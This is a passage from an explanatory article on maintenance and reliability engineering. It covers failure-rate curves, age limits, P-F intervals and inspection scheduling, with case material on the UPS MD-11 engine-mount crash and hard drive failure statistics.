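The stress and resistance model offers one explanation. Suppose a gearbox takes a severe jolt once every 100 hours on average, and one jolt in 50 is strong enough to break it. As long as that share holds, the gearbox fails at a rate of one per 5,000 hours, whatever its age. It may be losing resistance during this time, but its failure rate stays level until weaker jolts can break it. If the share of dangerous jolts rises to one in 25, the failure rate doubles. An overhaul before weaker jolts become dangerous restores resistance but does not lower the failure rate.

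EPRI's second reason is that wear itself can begin at random. Suppose grit gets into a bearing once every 10,000 hours on average, and the bearing seizes 500 hours later. No bearing fails in its first 500 hours. After that the hazard is constant at one per 10,000 hours, because grit is just as likely to have entered 500 hours ago in a bearing still running at 5,000 hours as in one still running at 50,000. This is an extreme version of pattern D, with a low risk when new and then a plateau. Physical deterioration causes all of these failures, but after the first 500 hours the bearing's age does not help predict when it will fail.

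EPRI estimates that typically 25% to 75% of a component's failure mechanisms are random. That range is too wide to be much use for any particular machine, but even 25% would contribute substantially to a flat failure-rate curve.

### Differences between units

A curve can also be flat, or even fall, because the units behind it are not alike. Suppose 500 units fail at a constant rate of one per 100 hours and another 500 at one per 1,000 hours, and an analyst who cannot tell them apart plots all 1,000 together. At the start the hazard is the average of the two rates, 0.0055 per hour. After 300 hours only about 25 of the weak units are left, against about 370 of the strong ones, so the hazard among the survivors is

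(25 × 0.01 + 370 × 0.001) / 395 ≈ 0.0016 per hour.

The hazard has fallen by about 70%, although no unit has improved. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the general case, in which the hazard of two such groups together falls with age and approaches the lower of their rates.

Some of the infant mortality in failure records is probably of this kind. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a U-Shaped Failure Rate Function*, Bray, Crawford and Proschan (1967) suggest that a high early failure rate may reflect defective units that fail soon after they enter service. The good units may be no less likely to fail at 300 hours than on their first day.

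The same effect can conceal wear-out. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) reports that the mathematicians Finkelstein and Esaulova found that a mixture of units whose hazards all rise can have a falling hazard overall. If the units differ because of how they are used, an airline might find that a component wears out on short, dusty routes even though records for the whole fleet show no wear-out.

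*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted in 2000) examined the hours between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. In the pooled data, the hazard seemed to fall the longer a system ran. When Proschan analyzed each aircraft separately, the data fitted a constant hazard, but the constant differed from one aircraft to another. Long runs without failure were more likely to come from aircraft with a lower hazard, so they did not mean that the equipment was improving.

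The record for plane 7912 contains 30 intervals between failures, ranging from 1 to 261 hours and averaging about 60. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) tested them against a constant hazard and found no significant departure. The fit is loose, since half the intervals were shorter than 22 hours, while a constant hazard with the same average would give a median of about 41. Plane 7916 averaged 107 hours between failures over the six intervals reproduced in *Improved estimation of positive powers of scale parameters of exponential distributions* (2026). Six intervals are too few to show that 7916 was more reliable, so the case for differences between aircraft depends on the fleet as a whole.

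Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, reanalyzed the fleet and confirmed that failure rates differed between aircraft. Relative to an average of 1, the rates had an estimated variance of 0.11, so a typical aircraft's rate was about a third above or below average. Under the distribution Lindqvist assumed, this variation makes the pooled hazard 25% lower after a run three times the average length than immediately after a repair.

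Unlike Proschan, Lindqvist also found that failures became slightly more frequent as the aircraft accumulated hours, by about 12% for each doubling of age. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.022).

Pooling is hard to avoid when failures are rare. EPRI explains that nuclear plants have few copies of each component, so analysts combine records from different plants, manufacturers and maintenance programs. Even then, an estimate of a constant failure rate is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction, and usually by three to five. A gentle rise like pattern C would be almost impossible to detect. Four of EPRI's nine reasons are record limitations of this kind, so a flat rate in plant data is weaker evidence against aging than a flat curve from a large airline fleet.

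### The hazard of a unit and the failure rate of a repaired system

Proschan and Lindqvist could both be right about the air conditioners because they measured time from different starting points. Proschan's hazard depends on the hours since the last failure, while Lindqvist's 12% rise is measured over the hours since the start of the record, counting every failure.

Engineers often use "failure rate" for two different quantities, and a glossary from Idaho National Laboratory defines both. For a repairable system, it is the expected number of failures per unit of time. For a non-repairable item, it is the hazard rate, which is conditional on the item's survival so far. In a 1984 book on repairable systems, Ascher and Feingold complained that researchers and practitioners did not recognize how differently the two cases need to be analyzed.

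For example, suppose a pump runs for 300 hours before its first failure, then for 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 hours between later failures. The pump is getting worse. But if an analyst treats the six intervals as the lifetimes of six separate pumps, the analysis ignores their order. A pump with the same intervals in reverse, which is getting better, would give the same hazard curve.

Ascher (1970) had already shown in *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates* that when an engineer knows nothing about the first failure of a two-part system, the times to the first and second failures are independent and follow the same distribution only if both parts have constant hazards. An analyst who treats the intervals as interchangeable therefore comes close to assuming that nothing wears out.

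The analyst also has to decide, as SUBMEPP did, how a repair changes a machine's age. Lindqvist describes two extremes. A *perfect repair* makes the machine as good as new, so its hazard restarts from age zero. A *minimal repair* returns the machine to its condition just before the failure, so its hazard continues from the same age. Replacing one small part in a large machine is close to a minimal repair, and Bray and colleagues treated repairs as minimal in their records. In their worked example, a unit that fails at age 4 goes back into service at age 4, and only an overhaul resets its age to zero.

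After a long history of repairs, the ten-part unit fails at a constant rate, even though each part becomes more likely to fail as it ages. An engineer could wrongly conclude from the constant rate that no part wears out, or from worn parts that the whole unit has a wear-out age.

### What an age limit does to an engine

Nowlan and Heap calculated how an age limit would affect the JT8D-7 engine, whose conditional probability of failure rises slowly with age. The table shows their results for a million hours of operation. The last row is a rough estimate from the 69.2% of engines that survive to 1,000 hours, assuming a steady failure rate up to that age.

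| Age limit | Failures | Scheduled removals | Total shop visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 0 | 552 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |
| 1,000 hours | about 370 | about 830 | about 1,200 |

The 2,000-hour limit cuts failures by 136, or a quarter, because the engine does age. About 42% of engines (302 of the 718 removed) reach the limit, and without it they would have run for roughly another 1,000 hours on average. Their failure rate past 2,000 hours would thus have been about 1,000 per million hours, compared with 416 before it, a considerable but gradual rise.

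But the airline has to remove 302 working engines to avoid those 136 failures, or 2.2 engines for each failure avoided. The limit therefore saves money only if a failure costs more than 2.2 times as much as a scheduled overhaul. The 1,000-hour limit is much worse value. Compared with the 2,000-hour limit, it avoids fewer than 50 additional failures but requires over 500 more scheduled removals.

If the hazard had been constant, the same limit would have prevented no failures. An engine with the same average life of about 1,810 hours and no aging would still fail 552 times per million hours, but a 2,000-hour limit would raise its shop visits to about 826. The extra 274 visits would all be for engines no more likely to fail than their replacements.

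When differences between units cause the falling curve, an age limit can do harm. In the mixed group of 1,000 units, 94% of those still running at 300 hours are strong ones. Replacing all the survivors from the same mixed supply would raise the hazard from 0.0016 back to 0.0055 per hour. Overhauling them would at least keep the strong units in service.

When a unit's failure curve is flat because its parts have mixed ages, replacing all the parts together could reduce failures. Replacing all ten parts of the ten-part unit every 1,000 hours would cut failures from 1.46 to about 0.1 per 1,000 hours. But the unit would use about ten parts in that time instead of 1.46, and most of the discarded parts would have many thousands of hours left. Replacing only the 2,000-hour part every 1,000 hours would avoid about 0.4 failures per 1,000 hours and use only about 0.6 more parts, so an age limit is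 useful for that part and not for the whole unit.

A level failure rate is therefore not enough to prove that overhaul is useless, and United's trials of longer intervals are better evidence.

### How overhaul brings back infant mortality

An overhaul can also introduce faults, which the arithmetic so far has left out. Mechanics who dismantle a working unit may damage a seal, leave a fastener loose or install a defective new part. Acar lists production errors and the inexperience of maintenance staff among the causes of early failures, and an overhaul exposes the unit to both again.

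Suppose 100 pumps each fail at a steady rate of one failure per 2,000 hours, and one overhaul in twenty leaves a fault that soon stops the pump. Without overhauls, the group has 50 failures in 1,000 hours. If the owner overhauls every pump once during that period, there will be about 55. If a manager responds to the extra failures by overhauling the pumps every 250 hours, on the old reasoning that more frequent overhauls give more protection, there will be about 70.

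The same thing can happen with any item that follows pattern F, the most common of United's six. By the time such an item reaches an age limit, it has usually passed through its riskiest period, and the overhaul sends it through that period again. How much harm this does depends on the quality of the work. Some of the early risk comes from repairs the owner cannot avoid, because a failed unit has to go to the workshop anyway. Scheduled overhauls, however, add visits that no failure required.

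### When an age limit does help

Nowlan and Heap accepted scheduled overhaul only if the item's conditional probability of failure begins to rise rapidly at an identifiable age, most units survive to that age, and overhaul can restore the item's original resistance to failure.

The JT8D-7 fails the first test because its risk of failure rises with age but never turns sharply upward. An overhaul limit could still save money if engine failures were expensive enough, but the owner would have to compare costs to choose the age at which to set it.

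The second condition rules out limits that come too late to affect most units, like United's 6,000-hour limit for a component that fails every 2,000 hours on average. An earlier limit would affect more units, but overhauling them does no good if they have not yet begun to wear out.

Whether an overhaul can restore resistance to failure depends on what has deteriorated. A new rubber bladder restores the submarine's desurger, but cleaning and adjusting won't restore a casing weakened by metal fatigue, so the owner would have to discard it. For parts whose failure could kill people, maintainers use tests to set a discard age well below the age at which any failures are likely.

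Simple items meet these conditions far more often than complex ones. A tire wears out mainly in one way, most tires last long enough to do so, and retreading or replacing the tire fixes the problem. For a complex item, maintainers usually have to find the one part or failure mode that wears out and set the limit for that.

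## The P-F interval: how warning time sets the inspection schedule

An age limit is useful only if failures become more common after a certain age, which isn't true of most complex items. Their parts still deteriorate, though, and a mechanic can sometimes see or measure the damage before it causes a failure. *On-condition inspection* means checking for such damage repeatedly. The mechanic removes or repairs a unit only if it fails the check, regardless of its age.

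The mechanic looks for a *potential failure*, an identifiable condition showing that a functional failure is approaching. Nowlan and Heap's example in the 1978 report was an aircraft tire. A mechanic measures the tread and removes the tire when it has worn to a set depth. The tire could make more landings, but further wear would eventually damage the carcass underneath, and the airline could then no longer retread it. The set tread depth is the potential failure, and the damaged carcass is the functional failure. In a metal structure, the potential failure is a fatigue crack large enough for an inspector to find. The functional failure occurs when the crack has grown so long that the part can no longer carry its required load.

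Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for on-condition inspection:

1. Mechanics can detect reduced resistance to a particular failure mode.
2. Engineers can define a potential-failure condition that an explicit task will detect.
3. The time from that condition to the functional failure is reasonably consistent.

The tire meets all three conditions. Tread depth shows how much resistance is left, a gauge gives a definite limit, and each landing removes a similar amount of rubber. An instruction to "check the pump for wear" fails the second condition because two mechanics would set different limits. A bearing fails the third if it can seize anywhere from ten minutes to ten months after it first makes a noise.

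Engineers now call the time in the third condition the *P-F interval*. P is the point when an inspector can first detect the potential failure, and F is the functional failure. Nowlan and Heap had already described this interval and scheduled inspections within it. The name spread mainly through Moubray's RCM2 books and courses, which reached the armed forces as well as factories. *JAP(D) 100C-22* (2012), a British military maintenance guide, lists Moubray's book next to the airlines' MSG-3.

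### From warning time to inspection dates

Many failure modes give several warning signs, so the planner first chooses which one to look for. A worn bearing, for example, may first vibrate differently, then shed metal into the oil, then run hot. An earlier sign leaves more time to act but usually takes a better instrument to detect.

Suppose a crack in a bracket doubles in length every 1,000 flights, and the bracket breaks when the crack reaches 64 mm. An inspector with a flashlight can find the crack at 16 mm, two doublings before the bracket breaks, so the P-F interval is 2,000 flights. An eddy current probe, which senses how a crack disturbs a current induced in the metal, can find it at 1 mm, six doublings or 6,000 flights before the break. The probe doesn't change when the bracket breaks, but it moves P earlier, so the airline can inspect a third as often. However, mechanics may have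 to take the structure apart to use the probe, and they will discard brackets that had thousands of flights left.

Next the planner estimates the shortest P-F interval likely to occur, rather than the average. Suppose a factory has records of five pump bearings that seized 14, 17, 19, 22 and 28 months after their vibration first changed. The average is 20 months, but three of the five bearings seized sooner than that. A careful planner would use 14 months, or somewhat less, because five bearings are too few to establish the shortest possible interval.

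Records like these are rare because a factory that finds a failing bearing normally replaces it and never learns how long it would have lasted. Airlines had the same problem when age limits made them remove every old unit. When a failure would be dangerous, nobody can responsibly leave units running to find out. For questions about age and reliability, *JAP(D) 100C-22* relies on operating experience for ordinary items, and on controlled tests and analysis of chance events for safety-critical ones. The same division makes sense for warning times.

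The planner then subtracts the time needed to act. If the factory needs two months to get a new bearing and arrange a shutdown, 12 of the 14 months are usable. A fault that becomes detectable the day after an inspection won't be found until the next one. With perfect inspections every 12 months, the factory would find every such fault at least two months before failure.

The inspection interval does not depend on how often the bearing fails. A bearing that fails once in 20 years needs the same interval as one that fails every two years, if both give 14 months' warning. The failure rate matters in deciding whether the inspections are worth their cost. Age can also affect when inspections start. If engineers have good evidence that no crack starts before 10,000 flights, they can begin inspecting then, but the interval between later inspections still depends on how fast a crack grows.

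### Allowing for missed faults

Inspectors sometimes miss faults, so the planner has to fit several inspections into the usable time. If each inspection finds an existing fault with probability q, and the inspections are independent, then n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the pump's 12 usable months.

| Inspections in 12 months | Gap between them | Faults missed if q = 0.8 | Faults missed if q = 0.5 |
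|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 months | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 months | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.16% | 6.25% |

If the factory will accept missing 1% of faults and q, the chance that an inspection catches a fault, is 0.8, it needs three inspections, one every four months. A common rule of thumb is to inspect at half the P-F interval, which gives two inspections and misses 4% of faults. The rule doesn't depend on q. If q were 0.5, two inspections would miss a quarter of the faults, and the factory would need seven to get below 1%.

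For a tolerated miss rate a, solving (1 − q)ⁿ = a gives the number of inspections directly:

n = ln a / ln(1 − q).

*The Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (Naval Air Systems Command, 2016) sets out the US Navy's own method for aircraft. For failures that threaten safety or the environment, Reliabilityweb gives the manual's formula as I = P-F/n, where I is the time between inspections, P-F is the P-F interval (the hyphen is not a minus sign), and n is the number of inspections in that interval. A second equation includes the acceptable probability of missing a potential failure, as does the formula for n given here.

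For the pump, n is 2.86, so the gap between inspections is 12 months divided by 2.86, or 4.2 months. At that spacing, 12 months usually contain three inspections but sometimes only two, so the factory would miss about 1.2% of faults. Rounding n up to three keeps the share of missed faults below 1%.

The Navy's formula divides the whole P-F interval without first subtracting the time needed to act. That is reasonable for an aircraft that mechanics can ground until they repair it. It would be less safe for the pump, which has to keep running while the factory waits for a bearing.

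When a failure costs only money, the half-interval rule can be a good choice. Suppose the pump's bearing develops a fault once in ten years on average, an inspection costs $200, and a seizure costs $20,000 more than a planned repair. Without inspections, the factory loses an average of $2,000 a year. With q at 0.8, one inspection a year reduces the cost of inspections and missed faults to $600, and two reduce it to $480. A third would raise it to $616, because the inspection costs more than the seizures it prevents. If a seizure could kill someone, the planner would start from the risk people are willing to tolerate, and a 4% chance of missing a fault might be far too high.

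The formula overstates the benefit of repeated inspections when they miss the same faults. Suppose inspectors find 80% of cracks because the other 20% are hidden under a bracket. The average q is still 0.8, but three inspections miss 20% of the cracks instead of 0.8%. More visits would not reduce that figure, but a different inspection method would help. The formula can also understate the benefit, because cracks grow and an inspector is more likely to find one on the third visit than on the first.

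### Warning times that vary

So far, the warning time has been the same for every fault. The operational researcher A. H. Christer dropped that assumption in the *delay-time model*, which Christer and colleagues developed from the 1970s onward. The delay time is the P-F interval, measured from when an inspector could first notice a defect to the failure it causes. The model lets it vary from one defect to the next.

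In the simplest version, defects appear at random moments and an inspector arrives at regular intervals of T and finds every defect present. A defect causes a failure only if its delay time runs out before the next visit. The wait for that visit can be anything from zero to T, with every length equally likely. If delay times vary exponentially about a mean of m, a defect fails within a wait of u with probability 1 − e^(−u/m). Averaging this over all waits from zero to T gives the share of defects that the inspector misses:

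1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

| Gap between inspections | Missed if every delay time equals the mean | Missed if delay times vary exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| The mean delay time | 0% | 37% |
| Half the mean | 0% | 21% |
| A quarter of the mean | 0% | 12% |
| A tenth of the mean | 0% | 5% |

Even with perfect inspections, a factory that inspects at intervals of half the average warning time would miss about one fault in five. Once the interval is short, halving it roughly halves the share of faults missed, but no interval brings that share to zero.

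Imperfect inspections miss somewhat more faults. Three inspections every 12 months, each with q = 0.8, miss 0.8% of faults when every fault gives exactly 12 months' usable warning. If warning times are instead exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months, the same schedule misses about 21%. Most of these faults cause failure before their first inspection, so a more reliable instrument that detects faults no earlier would catch few of them. An instrument that detected faults earlier would lengthen the delay times.

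The exponential distribution is a pessimistic assumption because almost a tenth of its delay times are shorter than a tenth of the mean. Tread wear and crack growth are usually more regular. If delay times were spread evenly between half the mean and one and a half times the mean, perfect inspections at intervals of half the mean would catch every developing failure. This is why Nowlan and Heap required a reasonably consistent P-F interval, and why a planner should apply the half-interval rule to the shortest likely warning time, not the average.

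Christer also had a way to compensate for the shortage of records. Whenever mechanics found a defect, analysts asked them how long ago they could first have noticed it and how much longer the part would have lasted. The answers are guesses, and a mechanic who has never seen a part fail may guess badly. But the guesses give the analyst some information about every defect, including the many that mechanics repair before the part fails.

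### The loss of UPS flight 2976

On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed just beyond the runway. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined a probable cause. At the end of a hearing in May 2026, it said it hoped to finish its report within a year (NTSB, 2026). The evidence it has released already shows how the inspection schedule came to be badly matched to the fault.

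The aircraft was an MD-11F, a three-engine freighter designed by McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997. Each wing engine hangs from a pylon. The pylon's rear attachment has two metal lugs, one in front of the other. Together they hold a single spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a ring called a race. A bolt through the ball joins the pylon to the wing.

The race had broken in two. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started around the whole circumference of a groove on its inner surface and covered about 75% of the fracture. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* also describes fatigue cracks in both lugs. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) explains that a damaged race can change how the lugs share the load, which can bend or crack them. As the aircraft lifted its nose, the load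 on the cracked lugs peaked and both broke.

A broken race was therefore a potential failure of the engine mount. It was visible because the two halves of the race can slide out past the faces of the lugs. To set an inspection interval, engineers needed to know how long the lugs would hold after the race broke.

Boeing had in effect decided the lugs would hold indefinitely. In September 2007, mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's MD-11 after only 6,058 flights. Aviation Week reports that Boeing's safety review board judged the problem "not a safety issue". Boeing argued that its analysis of the lug crack showed "practically no growth" and that if one lug failed, the other would hold. It also relied on routine visual inspections to find damage. The argument about the second lug is sound only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, and a broken race can damage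 both.

Boeing wrote to operators in 2008 to recommend a new bearing without the groove. It wrote again in 2011, reporting four broken races on three aircraft and saying that such a failure would not endanger a flight. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. UPS considered both and decided it did not need to act. In the 2011 letter, Boeing also told operators that the maintenance manual now included a check for a protruding race, but it still allowed them to install the old type of bearing.

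Three tasks in UPS's program bore on the rear mount:

| Task | When due | Status at the time of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| General and detailed visual inspections of the mount | Every 72 months | Last done October 28, 2021 |
| Lubrication of the bearings | Every 24 months or 4,800 hours | Last done October 18, 2025 |
| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | First due at 29,200 flights | Not yet done, at 21,043 flights |

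The last visual inspections were in October 2021, four years before the engine came off. If the race broke after those inspections, the warning lasted at most four years, too short for inspections six years apart to catch reliably. Even a four-year warning would include an inspection only two times in three. According to Aviation Week, Boeing's safety argument assumed that general and detailed inspections would alternate, so that a mechanic examined the mount every 30 months. UPS's records show both inspections on the same day, with the next pair not due until 2027.

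The race may instead have already broken by October 2021 without the mechanics noticing, possibly because they were not looking for it. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), the contractor STE San Antonio Aerospace said that UPS had required its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. UPS replied that it had relied on Boeing's assurance about safety, and that Boeing had never added the new bearing check to the federally approved maintenance schedule. If the contractor is right, q for this fault may have been close to zero, and more frequent visits under the same instructions would have achieved little. Mechanics had lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash, when its race was probably already cracked.

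The special inspection of the lugs was more thorough, but it was first due at a set age, originally 19,900 flights. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to raise the figure to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. (Aviation Week dates the request to 2014 and other reports to 2015.) Boeing supported the change with a fatigue calculation based on data from the aircraft's original certification. According to Newsday (2026), the change let airlines do more of their major maintenance at one time, so aircraft spent less time on the ground.

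Under the old limit of 19,900 flights, the inspection would have come due 1,143 flights before the crash. It might well have prevented the accident, depending on how far the damage had progressed by then. But the old limit was too late for the earlier cases. In AVweb's *Guest Post*, the safety engineer Teresa Konopka lists five in which races broke well before that limit, after 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 flights. The earliest involved a cracked lug. Calculating when a lug will crack beside a sound bearing is of little use once the bearing has broken.

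Boeing and the FAA had some of the evidence they needed for a better estimate. The first known case, in 2002, had left a lug bent, and a later one had left a gap between the lugs. But the evidence was scattered, and Aviation Week counts ten earlier bearing failures, of which seven were reported to Boeing, four to the FAA, and only two to both. An FAA adviser, Melanie Violette, testified that the 2007 report of a cracked lug never entered the formal safety process, and that the decision might have been different if it had. Reports were also easy to overlook, since Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 a year through that process and only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action.

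The way the parts were classified made the mistake easier. At certification, the lugs counted as principal structural elements, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but the bearing did not. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* now thinks the bearing should have counted too, because its failure can shorten the fatigue life of the lugs.

After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s, found broken races on three and retired the fleet. FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 under new rules. It will replace each bearing every 4,000 flights and inspect it every 450 with an eddy current probe, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. The replacement limit is about two-thirds of the earliest known age at failure. But age alone was a poor guide to the condition of the old bearings. Some FedEx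 aircraft had no visible problem after 24,000 flights, about four times the age at which the 2007 bearing had broken.

The probe can also find a crack before the race breaks, so P now comes before the lugs are at risk. If the race broke 2,000 flights after the probe could first detect the crack, mechanics would have at least four chances to find it. At q = 0.8, they would miss about one crack in 600.

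## Failures unrelated to age can still give warning: how often they do

Age was a poor predictor of which MD-11 bearing would break next, but a mechanic who knew where to look could see a broken race before the lugs failed.

Whether older units in a fleet are more likely to fail than younger ones is a separate question from whether a single unit shows signs before it fails. The six patterns deal only with age. An analyst can draw them from the ages at which units failed and the number still running at each age, without knowing how any unit looked or sounded beforehand.

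### The same age curve with any amount of warning

The earlier example of grit in a bearing separates the two questions exactly. Grit enters at random, once every 10,000 hours on average, and the bearing seizes exactly 500 hours later. A bearing still running at age t, where t is more than 500 hours, must have been free of grit at age t − 500. The share of bearings that survive to age t is therefore

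S(t) = e^(−(t − 500)/10,000).

This share shrinks by about 1% in every 100 hours, so the hazard is constant at one failure per 10,000 hours.

But every bearing that seizes has first run for 500 hours with grit in it. A vibration meter that can detect the grit as soon as it enters gives 500 hours' notice of every failure, but if the vibration changes only two minutes before the seizure, the notice is useless. The age curve is the same in both cases because it depends only on when the bearings seize.

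If the delay varied between 100 and 900 hours instead of always being 500, the hazard would climb until 900 hours but would still level off at one per 10,000.

The choice of maintenance makes a large difference even though the curve is flat. The table compares three policies over a million running hours, assuming the meter detects all grit immediately.

| Policy | Seizures | Bearings removed before they seize |
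|---|---|---|
| Run every bearing until it seizes | 95 | 0 |
| Replace every bearing at 5,000 hours | 88 | 155 |
| Check every 250 hours and replace those with grit | 0 | 99 |

The age limit prevents only seven seizures, in bearings that grit happened to enter shortly before they were replaced, and it takes about 21 removals to avoid each one. The checks prevent every seizure and use fewer bearings, but someone has to make 4,000 checks.

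### Four combinations

Failures can be related to age or not, and can give warning or not, in any combination.

| | Detectable sign beforehand | No recorded sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| More likely with age | Truck tires | Some hard drives in an aging computer |
| Little related to age | Torpedo-tube cylinders | Some hard drives in mid-life |

*P-F Curve for Reliability*, a paper on Reliabilityweb by the RCM2 consultant Moubray, uses truck tires as an example. Tires on similar trucks that work the same routes wear out at similar distances, and a gauge shows how much tread is left. In the example, most tires last between 30,000 and 50,000 miles. Retreading every tire at 30,000 miles avoids nearly all wear failures but wastes a lot of rubber. Checking the tread every 2,000 miles and retreading only worn tires lets them run about 40,000 miles on average before retreading, a third longer.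 So an age limit is not necessarily the best choice, even when age predicts failure well.

The cylinders are the ones on Trident submarines, whose deterioration showed up in pressure and timing tests despite a nearly flat failure curve.

Failures without a sign are harder to document, because someone must have looked for signs and found none. Hard drives provide some evidence because they record their own errors. Schroeder and Gibson's *Disk failures in the real world* found that the drives in one supercomputer needed replacing more often as the machine aged, but the replacement log did not track warning signals, so it can't show how many of those failures gave warning. Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso's *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* found that more than a third of the drives that failed at Google had recorded no sign of trouble. At the storage company Backblaze, where failure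 rates are fairly even for most of a drive's life, some drives also fail without a recorded sign.

### Wrong conclusions from a flat curve

In *Optimising Maintenance*, Jantunen, Ferreira and colleagues (2017) infer whether a failure will give warning from how the failure rate changes with age. They call the six patterns "wear curves" and write that for three of them it is "not realistic" to expect any noticeable sign of a coming failure. They don't name the three, but they presumably mean the patterns without wear-out, since they place rolling bearings on the bathtub curve and consider them suitable for prediction. If they were right, monitoring would be useless for the 89% of United's items in patterns D, E and F, and the airlines would have gained little by replacing age limits with inspections.

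The height of a curve at 5,000 hours is the chance that units of that age will fail soon, not a measure of how worn they are. The curve can stay flat while individual units deteriorate, if the deterioration starts at random ages. An inspector who follows one unit over time may therefore see its vibration rise steadily even though the fleet's curve is flat. Jantunen and colleagues print a graph of this kind, showing the vibration of a single bearing in a laboratory. Such a graph is evidence about whether a failure gives warning, which the bathtub curve doesn't show because it only relates the chance of failure to age.

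Their inference has some basis, because some causes of failure are both random and sudden. A gearbox that breaks from a single severe jolt has a flat curve and may give no warning. An engineer who knows only that an item's curve is flat might therefore expect somewhat less warning than from an item that wears like a tire. To learn how much warning the item gives, the engineer has to look at how it fails.

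A flat failure curve is a reason to doubt an age limit, but it isn't evidence that an inspector could find signs of a coming failure. Condition monitoring therefore may not suit all of the 89% of items that have no wear-out age. Some failures will have neither a useful age limit nor a useful warning, and the airline percentages don't show how many.

### Moubray's estimate

The paper on Reliabilityweb gives Moubray's estimate that it is "not unusual" for condition monitoring to work for at most 20% of failure modes and to repay its cost in fewer than half of those. The remaining 90% or more would need some other treatment.

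Even so, the monitoring program could be large. Moubray says a detailed analysis of an average industrial operation is likely to find 5,000 to 10,000 possible failure modes. If monitoring is feasible for 20% of them, it would cover 1,000 to 2,000 failure modes, and it would be worthwhile for fewer than half of those.

The estimate rests on ten years of applying reliability-centered maintenance at more than 500 industrial sites in 27 countries, but Moubray gives no counts, and "not unusual" does not mean average. The figure also seems to come from analysts' judgments about which failure modes they could monitor, not from a record of which failures had given warning. It is best read as a practitioner's caution against expecting too much of monitoring.

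It also counts failure modes, not failures. Suppose a plant has ten failure modes and can monitor two of them. Monitoring could give warning of 60% of the plant's failures if those two modes cause 30 of its 50 failures in a year, but only 4% if they cause two.

Moubray's 20% may also cover only monitoring with instruments, since elsewhere the paper contrasts "high-tech condition monitoring" with watching a machine's performance and using the human senses. If the figure leaves out what an operator can hear, smell or read from an ordinary gauge, the share of failure modes with some detectable sign is higher. The share worth monitoring may also have grown, since Jantunen and colleagues report that good sensors have become much cheaper.

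### Hard drives and age

Hard drives allow something closer to a measurement of how often failures give warning, because large computer operators own many thousands of them and keep records of each one. A drive is a complex item, with electronics and small moving heads that read and write data on spinning magnetic disks.

Schroeder and Gibson (2007) used replacement records from 2001 to 2006 for about 100,000 drives. Only two sets of records were suitable for studying aging, because they covered similar drives for several years. In the supercomputer, which had 3,406 drives, the replacement rate nearly doubled from one year to the next early in the machine's life. By the fourth and fifth years, it was seven to ten times the rate implied by the manufacturer's figures. There was little infant mortality, and in one part of the machine no drive needed replacing in the first 12 months. The steady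 rise is closest to pattern C.

However, a replaced drive has not always failed. One manufacturer told the researchers that it found nothing wrong with 43% of the drives customers returned. Most of the supercomputer's drives had also entered service together, so they aged together. If the staff became quicker to reject drives over the years, or used them more heavily, the records would look the same as if the drives had deteriorated with age.

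Annual failure rates at Google ranged from 1.7% for drives in their first year to over 8.6% for three-year-old drives. Google bought each model for only a limited time, so the three-year-old drives were largely different models from the new ones. Pinheiro and colleagues attribute the high rates at three and four years more to those models than to aging, and report that the graph of failure rate by age changed significantly when they adjusted for model.

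Backblaze has published its drive records since 2013. Its October 2025 analysis, *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, reports a failure rate of about 1.3% a year for drives under one year old. The rate stays fairly even for most of a drive's life and peaks at 4.25% at ten years and three months. The peak was 14.24% at seven years and nine months in the company's 2021 analysis, and 13.73% at three years and three months in 2013. Better drives may explain some of the improvement. But Backblaze also retires drives that still work, so its records omit any later failures, just as airlines' age limits once hid how older components behaved.

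*Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) gives Backblaze's results for April to June 2026. Of 354,415 drives, 1,498 failed, an annual rate of 1.73% and the highest for some time. The following rates are for the 31 models, sorted by the average age of their drives.

| Average age of the model's drives | Drives | Failures in the quarter | Annual failure rate | Range between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
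| Under 2 years | 100,050 | 233 | 0.98% | 0% to 3.30% |
| 2 to 5 years | 130,883 | 442 | 1.36% | 0% to 4.07% |
| Over 5 years | 123,482 | 823 | 2.71% | 1.07% to 9.33% |

The oldest group fails almost three times as often as the youngest, but the models within each group differ by more than that. Two 12-terabyte HGST models have average ages of 78 and 84 months, yet the first fails at 1.08% a year and the second at 7.63%. A 24-terabyte Seagate model that averages one year old fails more often than an 8-terabyte Seagate model that averages nine and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* reports that Seagate and Toshiba drives failed at roughly twice the rate of those from HGST and WD. If a fleet's owner bought more drives from one maker in some years than in others, that alone could make the failure rate appear to rise, or not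 to rise, with age.

Drives probably become somewhat more likely to fail as they age. The studies disagree on whether the risk rises steadily or late in a drive's life, and age is a weak predictor of which drive will fail next.

### Hard drives and warning signals

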